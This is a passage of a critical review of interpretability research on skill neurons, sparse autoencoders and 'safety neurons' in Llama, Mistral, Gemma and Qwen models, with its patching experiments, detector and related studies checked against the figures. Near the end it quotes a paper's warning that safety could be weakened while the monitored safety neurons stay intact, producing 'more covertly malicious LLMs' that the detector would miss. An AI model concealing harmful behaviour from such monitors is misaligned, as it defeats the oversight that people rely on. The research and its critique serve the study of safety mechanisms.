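The same team used whole datasets to select neurons for abilities. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons selected from two halves of a dataset of school maths problems overlapped by 96.4%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, erasing the selected neurons reduced average accuracy on three datasets from 26.1% to 7.4%, while erasing random ones left it at 25.9%. This supports Wang's claim that a small share of neurons matters a great deal to a task.

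The erasure experiment does not show that each ability has its own neurons. The models solved almost no maths problems before the erasure, so the maths test could not reveal any loss of mathematical ability. Erasing the neurons selected on maths lowered accuracy on film reviews by 37 points, about as much as erasing those selected on a dataset of emotions, which lowered it by 36. Huang and colleagues suggest that the tasks share requirements such as comprehension and answering multiple-choice questions, in which case many of the neurons selected on maths have little to do with maths.

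### Wang's work on sparse autoencoders

Wang has also studied units other than neurons. His group's toolkit, OpenSAE, provides sparse autoencoders for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), Wang and his co-authors used these autoencoders to look for 145 features of English and Chinese, from plural nouns to politeness. The paper cites the polysemantic behaviour of neurons as a reason to seek finer units.

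For each linguistic feature, the researchers wrote 50 sentences containing it, then made the smallest change to each that would remove it, such as turning "is eaten" into "eats". They then looked for autoencoder units that were active for the original sentence and inactive for the edited one. Many units did well on this test. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) cites the work as confirmation that models encode precise linguistic attributes in separate sparse directions.

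The interventions give less support to that conclusion. Changing one unit in one layer had effects too small for people to notice easily, so Jing and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. Strengthening units for politeness made the text more polite in 60% of trials, compared with 32% for random units. Switching off units for simile reduced similes in 48% of trials, compared with 52% for random units. The researchers suggest that several units control the same phenomenon and that others compensate when one is off. Sparse autoencoders may therefore also spread one concept over many units, which is a standard objection to analyzing models by neuron.

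These interventions used random autoencoder units as the control, so they do not show whether neurons would have done better or worse. Arora and colleagues want every new method of this kind to include a comparison with neurons. A fair comparison would use the same model and task and change equal numbers of neurons and features. Researchers would need to measure the effect on the chosen skill and the damage to other skills, including on texts unlike those used to select the units. If features removed the skill without the damage to other abilities that neurons caused, that would justify the extra work of using an autoencoder. If neurons did equally well, as they did for verb forms, they would be preferable because they are simpler. Llama 3.1 8B would be convenient for this test, since OpenSAE already covers it.

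## Safety neurons: does safety training work through a small share of neurons?

The method for finding skill neurons needs a task with fixed labels, which safety lacks. If someone asks a chatbot for pranks to play on a senile relative, it may refuse, suggest something kinder or list some pranks. Whether the answer is safe depends on the whole text rather than any single word. Models also become safer mainly through further training, so researchers cannot isolate the behaviour just by changing the prompt.

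Chen and colleagues, including Wang, therefore compared a model before and after safety training. They looked for the neurons whose activations had changed most and called them safety neurons. Their preprint came out in June 2024, and a revised version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In both versions, they claim that patching about 5% of neurons restores at least 90% of a model's safety performance. The revision adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, and renames the first step of the method from "generation-time" to "inference-time activation contrasting".

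### Making a safer copy of a model

In 2024 the team started with versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma that had about 7 billion parameters each and had not been trained as chatbots. They first trained the models to reproduce example answers from about 110,000 conversations between people and AI systems. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, already made the models somewhat safer, because some of the example answers were safe responses to harmful requests.

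The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The team used 42,537 pairs in which people had marked the more harmful answer. For a prompt x with a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β [ log(p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x)) − log(p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, p₀ is that probability before this stage began, σ is the same function as in KEPLER's loss, and β is a constant that the team set to 0.1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the better answer by a larger factor than that of the worse one.

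For both stages the team used (IA)³, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns one multiplier for each neuron's activation. In Llama 2, this means training about 0.005% as many parameters as full training would. Each neuron's input and output weights stay the same, so its activations before and after safety training are comparable.

### Scoring the change

To score the neurons, the fine-tuned model first answers a prompt. Both models, the fine-tuned one and the one with DPO, then process the prompt and that same answer, and the program records every neuron's activation at each step of the answer. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the differences:

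S = √( (1/T) Σₜ (aₜ − a′ₜ)² )

T is the number of answer tokens over all prompts, aₜ is the neuron's activation in the fine-tuned model, and a′ₜ is its activation after DPO. With 200 prompts and answers of up to 256 tokens, the team had about 40,000 activations for each neuron.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and a neuron's activations are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 before DPO and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 after it. The differences are 0, 0.4 and −0.3, so the score is √(0.25/3), or about 0.29. A plain average of the differences would be only about 0.03, because the fall at one token mostly cancels the rise at another.

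Few neurons changed much. In Llama 2, only 876 had a score above 0.1 in the 2024 tests.

### Patching a whole answer

To test whether the high-scoring neurons make answers safer, Chen and colleagues used activation patching. The ordinary version tests the effect on the next token only, so they extended it to whole answers with what they call dynamic activation patching:

1. Run the safety-trained model on the prompt and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
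2. Run the earlier model on the same prompt, put the saved activations in place of its own for those neurons, and let all the others work as usual.
3. Take the token that the earlier model now predicts and add it to the prompt.
4. Repeat until the answer is complete.

The team patched the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, which made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. They took 200 test prompts from each of four red-teaming datasets (BeaverTails, RedTeam, HarmBench and JailbreakLLMs), which are collections of requests meant to draw out harmful answers. They cut answers off at 128 tokens.

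A separate model scored each answer for harm, where lower means safer and anything above zero counts as harmful. The scores correlated at −0.77 with GPT-4's harmlessness ratings, so they are a reasonable but imperfect measure.

### How much safety the patch restores

On BeaverTails, the fine-tuned Llama 2 had an average cost of −2.4, and DPO lowered it to −11.8. Patching the 20,000 neurons in the fine-tuned model lowered it to −12.0, about 102% of the reduction from DPO. On HarmBench, patching lowered the cost from 5.0 to −8.0, about 81% of the reduction from DPO, which lowered it to −11.0.

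The 2024 paper reports the cost scores but not these percentages, so the 2024 figures in the table were calculated from its rounded scores. The 2025 revision uses the same ratio to measure causal effect. Its figures come from a summary of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* on the website Paper Notes. All of them are for models that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

| Share of the safety gap closed (%) | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
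|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 2024 | 102 | 104 | 81 | 80 |
| Llama 2, 2025 | 101 | 101 | 76 | 73 |
| Mistral, 2024 | 97 | 87 | 82 | 74 |
| Mistral, 2025 | 90 | 80 | 74 | 75 |
| Gemma, 2024 | 81 | 67 | 71 | 77 |
| Gemma, 2025 | 96 | 84 | 79 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5, 2025 | 83 | 81 | 68 | 83 |

The claim of over 90% holds for three of the twelve combinations in 2024 and three of the sixteen in 2025. The averages are about 84% and 83%. Patching also worked less well on models without any fine-tuning. By the same calculation from the 2024 scores, it closed between 46% and 81% of the gap in ten of twelve cases. In the other two, both with Mistral, it closed slightly more than the whole gap in one and well over it in the other. The 90% figure is too high as a general description, but closing four-fifths of the gap with about a twentieth of the neurons is still a substantial effect.

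The patch did little damage to general language ability. In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The patch left it at 5.4 for the fine-tuned Llama 2 and raised it by no more than 0.5 in any model.

As a control, the team patched 20,000 random neurons, matching the number of safety neurons in each layer. This had no effect on safety. The comparison is not very demanding, because DPO had barely changed most neurons, and copying a nearly identical activation between the models should do almost nothing. A harder control would use neurons that some unrelated training had changed as much as DPO changed the safety neurons.

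Another problem is that the saved activations come from a complete run of the safety-trained model. In Llama 2 and Mistral, most of the safety neurons are in the later layers, where activations depend on everything the earlier layers have done, including the effects of small changes in neurons outside the chosen 20,000. Some safety neurons may therefore only pass on a signal that other neurons produced. The noise tests on skill neurons did not rule this out either. A stricter test would copy only the multipliers that DPO learned for the chosen neurons and let the earlier model compute its own activations.

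When the team repeated the training five times with different random seeds, more than 95% of the safety neurons were the same. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons already exist in the pre-trained model and that safety training uses them. The training method partly guarantees this conclusion, because (IA)³ only rescales existing neurons and cannot give them new weights.

The neurons' function remains unclear. The team checked which words the output weights of Llama 2's top neurons promote, and found words about food, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. That counts against the idea that safety training simply suppresses neurons that promote offensive words.

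### An explanation of the alignment tax

*KoLA* suggested that the alignment tax may be a loss of knowledge. Chen and colleagues use the term for a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, and they propose that it arises because the two goals require different activations from the same neurons.

In 2024 they trained separate models with DPO on seven datasets: two for safety, two for helpfulness, two for reasoning and one for information extraction. They then ranked each model's neurons by change score. In Llama 2 the rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, while those for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar to them. About 15,000 neurons ranked highly for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

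The team then patched these shared neurons in both directions between a model trained to be harmless and one trained to be helpful. A separate reward model rated helpfulness, so the two scales in the table are not comparable. A rise in cost means the answers became less safe.

| Model (2024) | Patch | Change in cost | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Helpful activations into the harmless model | +9.7 | +9.3 |
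| | Harmless activations into the helpful model | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | Helpful activations into the harmless model | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| | Harmless activations into the helpful model | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | Helpful activations into the harmless model | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| | Harmless activations into the helpful model | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Every patch moved safety and helpfulness in opposite directions, as the explanation predicts. But the team measured both on BeaverTails, whose prompts are meant to test safety. If someone asks how to hurt a person, a more helpful answer is nearly always a less safe one, whichever neurons are involved. The alignment tax that matters to most users is a loss of helpfulness on harmless questions, which this experiment did not measure.

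The overlap also makes "safety neuron" a doubtful name. If about three-quarters of the 20,000 change just as much when a model learns to be helpful, many of them may have a more general role in how a chatbot answers people. However, Chen and colleagues found that neurons identified from safety prompts worked better for safety than those identified from reasoning prompts, so the neurons are specific in another sense.

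Even if the two goals compete for the same neurons, the conflict may be avoidable. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose the right direction for its reasoning, in effect whether to fulfil a request or refuse it, and that the neuron is the basic unit of safety. According to their project page, *Superficial SA Hypothesis*, about 20% of a pre-trained model's units are redundant, and training safety into those units can minimise the alignment tax. They also report that freezing the 7.5% of components most critical to safety helps a model stay safe while it learns a new task.

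### Predicting unsafe answers

Chen and colleagues also used safety neurons to predict whether a model was about to write something harmful. Existing safeguards such as Llama Guard check an answer after the model has written it. A prediction based on the model's own activations could come earlier and save the computation needed to write the answer.

The detector is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the neurons' activations at the last token of the prompt. To train it, the team had the model answer each prompt and labelled the prompt unsafe if the answer's cost score was above zero. In 2024, a detector that used 1,500 safety neurons and was trained on BeaverTails averaged 79.4% accuracy on four other datasets. The Paper Notes summary gives 76.2% for the 2025 version.

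The detector did better on average with safety neurons than with random neurons, especially when it could use only 150 neurons. So information about the coming answer is spread fairly widely but is more concentrated in safety neurons.

The team then had models refuse whenever a detector predicted harm. The remaining answers were safer on average, for models with and without safety training. This average doesn't count refusals of harmless requests, so a detector that refused many of them could score just as well. An error rate of one in five is too high for a detector to be the only safeguard, though it might be useful as a fast first check before a slower one.

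### Stated limits and possible misuse

Chen and colleagues list three limitations. Patching can make an unsafe model safer only if a safe version already exists to supply the activations, so it can help researchers study safety training but cannot replace it. The results also depend on (IA)³, whereas developers often adjust all of a model's weights. After that kind of training, a given neuron may respond to different things than before, which would make a difference in its activation hard to interpret. The team finds some reassurance in a 2024 study by Andrew Lee and colleagues, which found that DPO left many of the weights related to toxic language largely unchanged and mainly reduced the neurons' activations. Finally, the team identified which neurons affect safety but not how they do so.

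In the paper's ethics statement, Chen and colleagues say they intend their work to help prevent harmful output, and they encourage others to use the findings to monitor and correct misbehaviour in models. They also warn that someone could undermine a model's safety while leaving its safety neurons intact, which might produce "more covertly malicious LLMs". Their own detector, which watches only these neurons, could miss such a change. To address the risk, they promised to release their code and data.

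### Other ways of finding safety neurons

Later researchers have mostly compared prompts instead of models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for neurons that are consistently crucial when a model handles harmful requests. A score that *SafeSeek* (2026) attributes to them makes the difference from Wang's method clear:

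S = P(active | harmful request) − P(active | harmless request)

A neuron that is active for 70% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a score of 0.6. A neuron that is active for 90% of each kind has a score of zero, no matter how much safety training changed it. Unlike the change score, this score should therefore exclude many neurons with a general role in answering people.

Zhao and colleagues found that their safety neurons account for less than 1% of a model's parameters and are mostly in the attention layers. Chen and colleagues could not have found neurons there, because they looked only at feed-forward neurons and their training method changed only those. The two results would be consistent if attention detects that a request is harmful and feed-forward neurons then shape the answer, but neither paper tests this.

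The revised version of Wang's paper directly compares its method with SN-Tune, developed by Zhao and colleagues. According to the Paper Notes summary, patching the neurons that SN-Tune selects closed little of the safety gap, typically between −10% and 30%. The test suits Wang's method because copying in post-DPO activations is most likely to have an effect for the neurons that DPO changed most. Neurons that detect harmful requests might be just as important but behave the same before and after safety training.

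Researchers also disagree over whether safety neurons are the same in every language. Zhao and colleagues found them to be language-specific. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), an ICML paper, started with the neurons that are active for unsafe requests in one language and excluded those that are also active for normal requests. Disabling the remaining neurons made models clearly less safe, while disabling random neurons had a negligible effect. The study then found a very small subset that several languages share and that affects safety in all of them. Most safety neurons could therefore be specific to one language, with a few shared by several. Models had fewer safety neurons and were less safe in languages with less training data, although a shortage of safety training in those languages could explain both.

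These studies support the idea that a small part of a model has a large effect on its safety, but their percentages measure different things. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues among the studies that together "establish" that safety relies on less than 1% of parameters. But the 20,000 safety neurons in Llama 2 hold about 3.6% of its parameters, based on the size of its layers. The 2026 paper also lists the claim that a sparse set of neurons can control safety among its own assumptions, so it adds little independent support.

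The strongest evidence for a more distributed mechanism comes from research on toxic language. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO works by weakening the neurons that promote toxic output. In four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral, those neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. A 2024 version of the research, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, had put the share at 31.8%. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from shifts in activation across all the feed-forward neurons.

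This agrees with Wang's finding that the neurons that matter for safety are not simply those that promote offensive words. A small share of neurons could still be enough, because Yang and colleagues grouped neurons by their connection to toxicity, while Chen and colleagues grouped them by how much they changed. A few thousand neurons with large changes could produce most of the effect even if all the others also shift slightly. To check whether the effect is as concentrated in the toxicity study's models as Wang's paper suggests, researchers could calculate change scores for the neurons in those models and measure how much of DPO's effect the top 5% account for.
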